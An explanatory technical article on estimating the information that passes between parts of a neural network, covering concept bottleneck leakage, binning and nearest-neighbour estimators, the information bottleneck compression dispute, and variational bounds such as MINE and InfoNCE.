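# Limits of measuring the information that passes between parts of a neural network

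## What it means to measure the information crossing an interface

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that scores its input on human-named concepts, then predicts a label from those scores. In the standard example, bird identification, one part of the network, g, turns a photograph x into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as black wings or a hooked beak. The other part, f, receives only those scores and predicts the species, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models on 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. A birdwatcher who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can overwrite that one score and run f again.

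The scores form an interface, the set of values that one part of a model passes to another. Each score is named after a concept, but g computes it from the whole photograph, so it may vary with the background or the bird's posture or species as well as with the wing. How much information about the photograph do the scores carry beyond the concepts they are named after?

A network's scores for a concept can sometimes carry a good deal of information that the true yes-or-no answers do not. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits, left out every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both is no for every image, so the true answers carry no information. Yet a second network that received only the two scores could tell odd digits from even ones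 with 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The scores are degrees of confidence, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit.

There is a similar gap in bird classification. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the human annotations of each photograph, and the best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used concept models on the same collection exceed 70%. Part of the difference may be harmless, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and some annotations are wrong, and because a network can pick up shades of a concept that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

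Some people who want to supervise AI systems propose building networks from modules with narrow interfaces, so that whatever one module computes for another has to appear in messages small enough for a person to follow. This plan depends on knowing how much information crosses each interface.

### Entropy, mutual information and a worked table

Information theory measures the amount in bits. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

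H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 200 equally likely species 7.6 bits, and a constant 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Z, never negative, and zero exactly when the two are independent. An equivalent formula, which also covers continuous variables, defines I(X;Z) as the average of log [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))]. The ratio compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if X and Z were independent.

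Suppose half of all birds have black wings, and a model gives each photograph a hard score, meaning a plain yes or no, that is right four times in five. The joint probabilities are:

| | Score Z: yes | Score Z: no |
|---|---|---|
| Black wings (C): yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Black wings (C): no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before seeing the score, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the wings. Afterwards the odds are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits. So I(C;Z) is only 0.28 bits, even though the observer can now guess correctly 80% of the time. The other formula gives the same result: 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28.

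To ask what else the score carries, one needs conditional mutual information. I(Z;X|C) is the information between Z and X among cases that share the same value of C, averaged over the values of C. If X is the photograph and the model computes Z from X alone, the total splits in two:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C).

The first term is the information the score carries about its concept, and the second is the information it carries about the photograph beyond that concept. An ordinary network gives the same photograph the same score every time, so the photograph determines Z and I(Z;X) equals H(Z), which is 1 bit in the table. Of that bit, 0.28 is about the wings. The other 0.72 is about whatever in the photographs makes the score wrong, perhaps shadow or a dark background. If the errors came from random noise unrelated to the photograph, the second term would be zero.

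Even a score that predicts its concept perfectly can carry other information. For example, a soft score between 0 and 1 might be 0.1 or 0.2 for pale wings and 0.8 or 0.9 for black ones, with the higher value of each pair when the bird is over water. A threshold of 0.5 recovers the wing colour without error, but if half the birds of each colour are over water, the score also passes a full bit about the background. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that training a score to predict its concept pushes I(Z;C) up but does not limit I(Z;X|C), which is zero only when the score carries nothing about the input beyond its concept. In the extreme case, a score could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective. Leakage scores often measure only the extra information about the label. *Tree-Based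 Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), for example, defines leakage as the information between the label and the soft scores given the hard ones.

Measuring the scores one at a time can also miss information that they carry together. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* (2016) gives a textbook example with two independent fair coins, X and Z, and a third variable Y that is 1 when they differ. Y alone carries no information about X, but it provides a full bit to someone who also knows Z. Similarly, two concept scores could each be independent of whether the bird is over water and yet together determine it. An auditor who measured each score separately would find that neither carried any information about this.

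### Processing and relabelling

The data processing inequality is the rule that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another variable. If the prediction Ŷ depends on the photograph X only through the scores Z, then I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z). So f cannot recover information about the photograph that g left out of the scores, and any such information that f or another reader extracts from the scores must have crossed the interface.

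The rule holds only if everything passes through Z. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes designs that give the label predictor extra, unnamed values alongside the concept scores. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, represent each concept with a list of numbers but show the user only a single score computed from that list. Saralajew and colleagues found that they could not reconstruct these models' predictions from the displayed scores, because the missing information about the species was in the lists. For such a model, even an exact measurement of the displayed scores misses the information that the label predictor receives through the lists.

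If h is one-to-one, so that its input can be worked out from its output, then I(X;h(Z)) = I(X;Z). Rescaling or reordering the scores does not change the number of bits, so an auditor need not worry about units. Encryption with a fixed key is also one-to-one, so an encrypted interface carries exactly as many bits as the readable original. The number of bits therefore does not show whether a person could understand what crosses the interface.

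### A case with an exact answer

For most continuous distributions there is no simple formula for the mutual information, which makes it hard to check a method of measuring it. Gaussian variables, the ones with bell-shaped distributions, are the usual way round this. Take two of them with correlation r, each scaled to variance 1. The second equals r times the first plus independent noise of variance 1 − r². Knowing the first therefore shrinks the variance of the second from 1 to 1 − r². The entropy of a Gaussian rises with half the logarithm of its variance, so the reduction is −½ ln(1 − r²) nats. For d independent pairs the amounts add up:

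I = −(d/2) ln(1 − r²).

With 20 pairs and r = 0.9, this gives −10 ln 0.19 ≈ 16.6 nats, or about 24 bits. The value rises steeply as r approaches 1, reaching 39 nats at r = 0.99 and 62 at r = 0.999.

A tester can draw samples at a chosen r, run an estimator on them and compare the estimate with the formula's value. The tester can also transform the variables, say by cubing every coordinate, without changing the right answer, because cubing is one-to-one. But success on these tests is weak evidence that an estimator will be accurate on a neural network's activations. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that the plain Gaussian case reduces to estimating correlations, which is much easier than the general problem, and that one-to-one transformations of Gaussian variables cannot produce every kind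 of dependence.

### Three claims an auditor might make

Someone who inspects an interface might want to state any of the following:

- At least b bits cross: I(X;Z) ≥ b.
- At most b bits cross: I(X;Z) ≤ b.
- Nothing crosses beyond the intended content: I(X;Z|C) = 0, where C now stands for all the intended concepts together.

Not everyone wants the last of these to be true. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete (a list without "scales" makes reptiles hard to recognise), and that a model with an incomplete list needs some extra information in its scores to be accurate. Even if that is right, an auditor would want to know how much extra information the scores carry.

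The digits experiment shows how a common kind of evidence, a reader's error rate, gives a lower bound on the information crossing an interface. Odd and even digits were equally frequent, so parity has an entropy of 1 bit. The reader guessed parity from the two scores and was wrong 31% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which links errors to uncertainty, at most 0.31 log₂(1/0.31) + 0.69 log₂(1/0.69) = 0.89 bits of uncertainty about parity remained. The two scores therefore carry at least 0.11 bits about parity, and at least as much about the image. The true concept labels never varied, so none of this information is part of the intended content.

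That is a lower bound. It supports the claim that at least 0.11 bits cross and refutes the claim that nothing extra crosses. The true figure could be 0.11 bits or 10, and a better reader, or one that tested for a property other than parity, might raise the bound. If the second network had done no better than guessing, the bound would have been zero, which is also compatible with 10 bits that this particular reader failed to use. Showing that at most b bits cross, or that nothing extra does, requires an upper bound, and failed attempts to extract information cannot provide one, however many there are.

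A second gap lies between a reader's true accuracy and its accuracy in a test. The 69% comes from a finite set of images, so 0.11 bits is an estimate, a number computed from samples that is meant to be close to the true value but is not guaranteed to be. A high-confidence lower bound is also computed from samples, but it has a stated high probability of being no larger than the true value. Suppose the test set held 1,000 images, drawn independently and kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then lets the auditor state with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 65.1%. If parity is evenly split, the lower bound falls from 0.11 to 0.07 bits. The margin is distribution-free, meaning it is valid whatever distribution the images come from.

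The literature uses "lower bound" more loosely than this. Several popular estimators use formulas, tabulated by Foresti and colleagues, that never exceed the mutual information when they average over the true distribution. In practice they average over a sample, so the result can exceed the mutual information and is an estimate rather than a lower bound. For true high-confidence lower bounds, a theorem limits how large a distribution-free one can be for a given number of samples.

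### The ceiling that needs no samples

One upper bound comes free. Since I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), and the entropy of a discrete variable is never negative, the information cannot exceed H(Z). Entropy in turn is largest when all values are equally likely. So if Z can take only finitely many values,

I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ (number of values Z can take).

Twenty hard yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ possible combinations, so they can carry at most 20 bits. This limit holds for any network and any distribution of photographs, and the auditor can calculate it without running the model. The true figure may be much lower, for instance if the concepts tend to occur together, but showing that requires samples.

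The bound depends on the scores being hard. Twenty soft scores stored as 32-bit numbers could pass up to 640 bits, and scores treated as exact real numbers could pass an unlimited amount. Even 20 bits is more than enough to tell apart every photograph in the bird collection. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of the 11,788 photographs a unique code, and eight are enough for the 200 species.

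Counting therefore supports the claim that at most b bits cross, but it does not show what those bits are about. The literature disagrees about whether hard concepts leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats models with hard concepts as free of leakage by definition, because they learn the concepts independently of the task and round each score to yes or no before the label predictor receives it. Hard concepts can still violate the stricter condition I(Z;X|C) = 0, since the 0.72 stray bits in the table came from a hard score. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless, randomly chosen hard concepts could capture more about the data than one might expect.

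In the usual preparation of the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, and each species ended up with its own combination. A network can therefore also get the labels right by recognising the species from any cue and reproducing its combination. Saralajew and colleagues note that such a network would reach 100% concept accuracy, even on photographs that do not show the wing.

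## Binning, nearest neighbours and the dispute over compression in hidden layers

Counting possible values gives no useful limit for soft scores or for a hidden layer, whose numbers, called activations, are computed between the network's input and output. Activations are practically continuous, so an auditor has to estimate how much information they carry. The oldest method is binning, in which the auditor divides the range of each variable into cells, counts the samples in each combination of an X cell and a Z cell, and computes the information from the table of frequencies, as for the table of wing scores.

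### Errors from bins and errors from counts

Binning replaces each value with the number of its cell, which discards differences within the cell. By the data processing inequality, the binned values share at most as much information as the original values. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, therefore treats the binned information as a lower bound, provided the analyst chooses the cells before seeing the data. Subdividing the cells can raise this bound towards the true value but cannot lower it.

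Finer cells also hold fewer samples each, which usually causes an error in the opposite direction. A small sample tends to look more uneven than the distribution it came from, just as ten rolls of a fair die will often miss one of the faces. Entropy computed from frequencies is therefore too low on average, and Paninski shows that this holds for every distribution. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z). The joint table has the most cells, so H(X,Z) is usually underestimated the most. Because this term is subtracted, the estimated information usually comes out too high.

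By a standard approximation, due to Miller and Madow, an estimated entropy falls short of the true value by (m − 1)/2N nats for m possible cells and N samples. With two independent variables, 10 bins for each and 1,000 samples, the estimated information is then about 0.06 bits when it should be 0. With 30 bins for each variable there are 900 cells, and the approximation predicts an error of 0.6 bits. The actual error for uniformly distributed variables is about 0.7 bits, so subtracting the predicted bias would not bring the estimate to zero. If the bins are so fine that every sample has its own row and column of the table, the estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even though the variables are independent.

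Paninski proved that common estimators, when misapplied, can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data. The analysis also implies that when there are few samples relative to cells, even corrected estimates remain biased, and the usual confidence intervals drastically understate the error. Better methods exist for estimating entropy from the cell counts, although they can't recover the information that the cells discard. Paninski constructed an entropy estimator with a guaranteed maximum error over all distributions, and Paninski's *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples* proves that an estimator can converge on the right entropy even when there are fewer samples than cells.

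### Counting neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid fixed cells by letting the data set the resolution around each sample. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Take one sample, a pair (x, z), and find its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Z.
2. Count the other samples whose X value lies closer than that distance, whatever their Z value. Call this number n_x. Count n_z in the same way.
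3. Repeat for all N samples and compute Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_z + 1)].

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the estimate is roughly the average of ln [kN / (n_x n_z)]. If X and Z were independent, about n_x n_z / N samples would fall close to the chosen one in both variables. The estimator compares that number with k. Suppose N is 1,000 and k is 3. If n_x is 60 and n_z is 50, independence would give 3 close samples, which equals k, so the contribution is about zero. If both counts are 10, independence would give 0.1 close samples. The value of k is 30 times that, so the contribution is about ln 30, or 3.4 nats.

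Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, because a very small k makes the estimate noisy and a large one blurs fine structure. To test for independence, they recommend a much larger k, up to half the sample. For every pair of independent variables they tried, the estimate was zero to within sampling noise, but they could not prove that this always holds. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026), a study of signals in mechanical materials, uses the nearest-neighbour method because the choice of bins changes the result and nobody knows which binning scheme is least biased.

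A nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information can change when each variable is transformed invertibly, although the true value stays the same. Kraskov and colleagues found that their algorithm failed on the raw values of one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results on the logarithms of those values. An auditor who rescales each of a layer's activations separately may therefore get a different estimate for the same interface.

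Strong dependence causes a worse problem. At least k − 1 samples are closer than the k-th neighbour in both variables, so neither n_x nor n_z can be less than k − 1. Putting that minimum into the formula gives

Î ≤ ψ(N) − ψ(k).

With 10,000 samples and k = 3, the estimate cannot exceed 8.3 nats, however much information the variables share. Twenty Gaussian pairs with correlation 0.9 share 16.6 nats, and the formula would need at least about 40 million samples to return that value. At correlation 0.99, the pairs share 39 nats, and the minimum rises to about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ samples.

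Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that a close variant of the estimator needs at least C·exp(I − ε) + 1 samples to come within ε nats of a true value I, where C lies between 0.37 and 1 depending on k. In their simulations, the number of samples needed was larger than this bound and grew at the same exponential rate. They attribute the failure to the estimator's assumption that the data are spread evenly within the small box around each sample. When Z nearly determines X, the samples lie along a thin line through the box and most of the box is empty, so the estimator understates how concentrated they are.

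Gao and colleagues address this by fitting a smaller, tilted box around the neighbours and correcting for the difference in volume. With 5,000 samples of noisy curves, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, while the original levelled off at a height set by the sample size. The correction no longer assumes that the data are spread evenly within each neighbourhood, but it does assume that they lie close to a straight line there, and estimates above the old ceiling depend on that assumption. Gao and colleagues add that the exponential sample requirement matters little when the only question is whether the information is zero. Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, later added error bars and a way to control the bias, but noted that provably no estimator works well on all data.

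### Two phases of training, or one

The best-known use of binning inside a neural network started a long dispute. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tested the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which holds that a good hidden layer keeps the information that helps to predict the label and discards the rest. The network took 12 binary inputs and predicted a binary label through hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Each hidden neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, to its weighted sum of inputs, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins. They could run all 4,096 possible inputs through the network and count how often each binned output occurred, so the sampling bias that worried Paninski did not arise.

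They reported a short fitting phase, in which each layer gained information about both the input and the label, and a longer compression phase, in which it lost information about the input. They proposed that compression explains why deep networks perform well on new data, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time.

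In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, the function max(0, x), which is more common in practice. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they divided the range up to the largest activation seen during training into 100 equal bins. This time the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

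"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" explains the difference between tanh and ReLU networks with a single neuron, which multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight w and then applies one of the two functions. When w is small, tanh is nearly a straight line over the range of its inputs, so increasing w spreads the outputs over more bins. When w is large, almost every tanh output is close to −1 or 1. About half the outputs then fall in each of the two end bins, and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. Weights tend to grow during training, so a tanh neuron gains binned information and later loses it. A ReLU neuron sends half the inputs to zero and spreads the other half more widely as w grows, so its binned information keeps rising.

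The placement of the bins mattered as much as the activation function. Compression disappeared from most layers when Saxe and colleagues analysed the same tanh network with bins that were narrow near −1 and 1 and wide in the middle. When they used the full precision of the computer's numbers, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) for almost all of training.

Their other experiments count against the proposed causes and effects of compression. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the whole dataset, which removes the randomness from the updates. Tanh networks trained on too little data compressed while they overfitted, and some networks that never compressed did well on new data. In one test, only 30 of 100 inputs were relevant to the task. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, but the total information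 about the input rose, so an auditor who tracked only the total would have missed the fall.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators, including the nearest-neighbour method, and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Another group then applied its own estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found both phases. Geiger's *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) listed 20 lines of work on the question, of which six had observed compression, five had not, and nine had mixed results.

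### Why the true value is infinite or constant

If a neuron's output Z copies an input X that is uniform on [0, 1], then with 10 equal bins, each bin holds a tenth of the inputs and the binned information is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. With 1,000 bins it is about 10 bits. Because Z reproduces every decimal place of X, each tenfold increase in the number of bins adds another 3.3 bits without limit, and the true mutual information is infinite.

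Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same reasoning to whole networks. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If the input is continuous and the activations vary continuously with it, the information between them is infinite. A theorem by Amjad and Geiger, restated in Geiger's review, extends this result to many common activation functions, including tanh and leaky ReLU, even when the activations do not have a continuous distribution.

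Researchers often treat their dataset as the whole population instead, with every item equally likely. The information is then finite but constant. Functions such as tanh are one-to-one, and for almost any choice of weights, two different items produce different activations, though the difference may be tiny. The exact activations therefore identify the item, so I(X;Z) equals the logarithm of the dataset size. For the network in the dispute, that is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Plain ReLU is a partial exception because it turns all negative values into zero and can give two items identical activations. In transformers, the networks behind language models, different texts generally produce different hidden states.

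So the tanh network's falling curve could not have reflected a fall in mutual information. When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, the curves flattened at 12 bits.

In a deterministic network the input determines the cell, so I(X;bin(Z)) is the entropy of the cells, which is high when the activations are spread over many cells and low when they gather in a few. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes. The binned information is 2 bits if each class forms a tight cluster in its own cell, 0 bits if the cells are so large that all the points fall into one, and 9 bits if every point has its own cell. The true value is 9 bits in all three cases. Geiger concludes that the compression in such plots is often geometric, meaning that the activations shrink or cluster.

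Because the binned number depends on geometry, it lacks two properties that make mutual information attractive. The data processing inequality can appear to fail, because each layer passes on its exact activations and the analyst bins them only afterwards. Lorenzen and colleagues found that, with 30 bins in a ReLU network, information about the label appeared to rise from one layer to a later one. The number also changes with the scale of the activations. Saxe and colleagues point out that dividing one layer's weights by some factor and multiplying the next layer's by the same factor leaves a linear network's output unchanged. If an analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a Gaussian activation of variance 1, the measured information is 3.3 bits. If the activation is 100 times smaller and the next weight 100 times larger, the same noise gives 0.007 bits, although the network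 computes the same function.

### Adaptive bins and noise

One reply is that infinite precision is irrelevant in practice, and that a sensible finite resolution makes the quantity meaningful again. Adaptive binning sets the resolution from the activations, for instance by giving every bin the same number of samples. This removes the dependence on scale, but researchers still have to choose the number of bins. For a single neuron with B equally filled bins, the estimate is always log₂ B, whatever the neuron has learned. Lorenzen and colleagues accept that adaptive bins are less sensitive to a bad choice, but think the resulting estimate has the same basic problems.

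Adding noise to the activations also gives a finite answer, because the noise hides the distant decimal places. If an analyst adds it only for the measurement, its size is as arbitrary as the width of a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network, adding a small Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation β to every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. Each layer then receives only the noisy values from the layer before, so the fine detail is lost and the data processing inequality holds. Low levels of noise did little harm on handwritten digits. A network made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, and 2,200 with β = 0.5.

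They could also estimate the information with a proven limit on the error, because they knew the distribution of the noise. But that limit grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For one plot of the small 12-input network, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more made no difference, so the guarantee does not apply to their published curves.

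With β = 0.005, the noisy tanh network compressed. Information in its fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and began to fall around epoch 80, as the activations for inputs of the same class drew together. Goldfeld and colleagues then constrained the network's weights during training, which kept most neurons away from the flat ends of tanh. The clusters did not form, compression almost vanished, and accuracy on new data was 98% instead of 97%. In the unconstrained network, the test loss started to climb at about epoch 3,200 while two layers were still compressing. These results support Saxe and colleagues' claim that networks can generalise well without compressing. However, a noisy linear network also compressed, so flat-ended functions are not the only cause of compression.

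The binned entropy rose and fell with the information in these noisy networks, but its values were different. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore recommend it as a measure of clustering, though it can miss clustering when a layer has many neurons. In a convolutional network for digits, they gave each neuron only two bins, but there were so many neurons that nearly all of the 10,000 images still landed in separate cells. The binned entropy stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training, and clustering was visible only in individual neurons and in the distances between pairs of images.

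### Exact calculation in low-precision networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem by making the bins part of the network. They trained networks that round every activation to one of 256 levels (8 bits) before passing it to the next layer. The networks learned with this rounding in place, whereas rounding the activations of a finished network would have been ordinary binning. Because the activations are discrete, the information between a layer and the dataset can be calculated exactly.

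Lorenzen and colleagues used the 12-input task again and averaged over 50 runs. Every layer whose values were not already near their maximum showed a fitting phase, and the output layer showed compression with both activation functions. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby were therefore right that compression is not always an artefact of binning, and Saxe and colleagues were right that it depends on the activation function and that some networks train well without it. Lorenzen and colleagues had hoped to settle whether a compression phase is a general feature of training, but they say they could not, because the answer varied with the architecture.

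On a second task, recognising handwritten digits, the method was useful only in a narrow range. A ReLU network with a two-neuron bottleneck layer showed small compression phases and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but the measured information stayed at its maximum in nearly every layer, even with 8-bit activations. At 32 bits, almost no information was lost between layers. At 4 bits, the small network's curves resembled the original binned ones, but the network fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse bins discard detail that a full-precision network uses.

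### What a binned number can tell an auditor

A binned estimate can support the claim that at least b bits cross an interface. If the interface is deterministic, the entropy of the cells is at most I(X;Z), and entropy computed from frequencies is too low on average, so both errors tend to underestimate I(X;Z). A particular set of samples can still give an unusually high figure. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result that Paninski also uses, limits the chance of this, because changing one of N samples can move the computed entropy by at most 2 log₂(N)/N bits.

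Suppose an auditor fixes the bins in advance, draws 10,000 inputs independently and computes a cell entropy of 9 bits. The margin for 95% confidence is about a third of a bit, so the auditor can conclude with that confidence that at least 8.6 bits cross. This lower bound holds for any input distribution. But it cannot exceed log₂ N for N samples, about 13.3 bits here, and it does not show what the information is about. Most deterministic interfaces with continuous values would pass such a test easily, since the true amount of information is usually infinite.

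A binned estimate can be low or falling no matter how much detail the bins hide, so it cannot show that at most b bits cross, or that nothing crosses beyond the intended content. For example, a soft wing score could reveal whether the bird is over water through a difference in its fifth decimal place. Thirty bins would hide that difference, but a label predictor that receives the score at full precision could use it.

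This changes if the network itself rounds the values at the interface, as in the networks of Lorenzen and colleagues. Only the rounded values then cross, so the number of possible combinations sets an upper limit on the information. Three neurons with 8-bit activations, for example, can carry at most 24 bits. The entropy computed from a sample will often be lower, but it isn't a safe upper limit because it tends to be an underestimate, as combinations that never appeared in the sample may still occur in use.

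## Neural estimators that learn a lower bound

Binning and neighbour counting become unreliable when an interface has many dimensions, as the hidden layers of modern networks do. In 2018 several groups instead trained a second network to tell true pairs from shuffled ones and computed the information from its outputs. A true pair is a photograph and the concept scores that g computed from it, while a shuffled pair is a photograph and the scores of another picked at random. If the scores carried no information about the photograph, both kinds of pair would have the same distribution, and no network could distinguish them better than chance.

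*DEMI* (Liao, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) explains the connection using a classifier that receives equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds that a pair (x, z) is true are p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z)). Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio over true pairs, so averaging a perfect classifier's log-odds over those pairs gives the exact value. In the table of wing scores, the odds are 1.6 to 1 (0.4/0.25) when the wing and the score match and 0.4 to 1 (0.1/0.25) when they do not, the same ratios that gave 0.28 bits earlier.

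A trained classifier is never perfect, and its errors can push this average above or below the true value. Most neural estimators therefore use a variational lower bound, a formula whose value is at most the mutual information, whatever function a network learns for it. The network, called the critic, outputs a number T(x,z) for each pair and is trained to maximize the formula's value.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound and MINE

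The Donsker-Varadhan bound, named after two probability theorists, is

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T],

where E_true is the average over true pairs and E_shuffled the average over shuffled ones. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, give a short proof:

1. Write W for E_shuffled[e^T], and define a new distribution over pairs, g(x,z) = p(x)p(z)e^T / W. Dividing by W makes its probabilities add up to 1.
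2. Rearranging gives T − ln W = ln [g(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))]. The right-hand side of the bound is the average of this logarithm over true pairs.
3. The mutual information is the average of ln [p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z))] over the same pairs. Subtracting one from the other leaves the average of ln [p(x,z) / g(x,z)].
4. That average is never negative. Since ln a ≤ a − 1, the average of ln (g/p) over true pairs is at most the average of g/p − 1, which is zero.

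The gap closes when g equals the true distribution, which happens when T is the log of the ratio p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z)), plus any constant. A poor critic makes the bound looser but still valid. For the wing table, suppose the critic outputs t for a match and 0 for a mismatch. With t = 1 the bound is 0.26 bits, and with t = ln 4 it reaches the true value of 0.28 bits. With t = 3 it drops to 0.06 bits, and with t = 4 it is negative.

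Belghazi and colleagues call their estimator MINE. It trains the critic as follows:

1. Draw a batch of true pairs, and shuffle the z values (or draw new ones) to make an equal number of shuffled pairs.
2. Compute the average of T over the true pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over the shuffled pairs.
3. Change the critic's weights slightly in the direction that increases this value.
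4. Repeat with new batches until the value stops rising, and report it as the estimate.

Taking the logarithm of a batch average makes the direction in step 3 slightly wrong on average, so Belghazi and colleagues replaced part of the calculation with a running average over many batches. With one pair of Gaussian variables, MINE and the nearest-neighbour method both came very close to the true value. With 20 pairs, MINE was much more accurate. Belghazi and colleagues also proved that the estimate converges on the true value given a suitable network and enough samples, but their theorem on how many samples are enough contains an error.

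Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that MINE's estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because MINE averages over samples. The logarithm of a batch average is, on average, smaller than the logarithm of the true average. MINE subtracts this logarithm, so its estimate tends to exceed the lower bound it is estimating.

The errors can be large. Liao and colleagues tested an unclipped estimator equivalent to MINE on 20 Gaussian pairs that shared 30 nats, with 160,000 training samples. The average estimate was about 46 nats. When they cubed the values of one variable, which leaves the true information unchanged, the average estimate fell to about 10 nats.

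### Two other bounds

The bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ) removes the troublesome logarithm. For any positive W, ln W is at most W/e. Substituting this into the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)].

For a fixed critic, the sample version of this formula is correct on average for any batch size. But the bound is looser than Donsker-Varadhan. In the wing example with t = 1, it gives 0.17 bits, while Donsker-Varadhan gives 0.26. The critic must also get the overall level of its outputs right, because adding a constant to T now changes the result.

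InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, turns the task into a multiple-choice question. The critic receives one x and K candidate values of z, of which one belongs to x. Its outputs determine a probability for each candidate, and training raises the probability of the right one. The estimate for a batch of K true pairs is the average over i of

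ln [ e^T(x_i,z_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j e^T(x_i,z_j) ) ].

The original derivation relied on an approximation, but Poole and colleagues proved that the expected value of this formula never exceeds the mutual information.

The estimate also cannot exceed ln K. The numerator, e^T(x_i,z_i), is one of the K positive terms summed in the denominator, so it can be at most the whole sum. The denominator is that sum divided by K, so the ratio is at most K. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) usually used a batch size of 128, which limited its estimates to ln 128 = 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. A critic that always picks the right candidate out of 128 has shown only that it can make a 7-bit distinction, whether the variables share 10 nats or 1,000.

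InfoNCE would need at least 16 million candidates to produce an estimate of 16.6 nats, the information shared by 20 Gaussian pairs with correlation 0.9. A joint critic, which takes x and z together as input, would have to score every combination, about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ in total. A separable critic processes x and z in separate networks and multiplies the results, so it needs far fewer network passes but can be less accurate.

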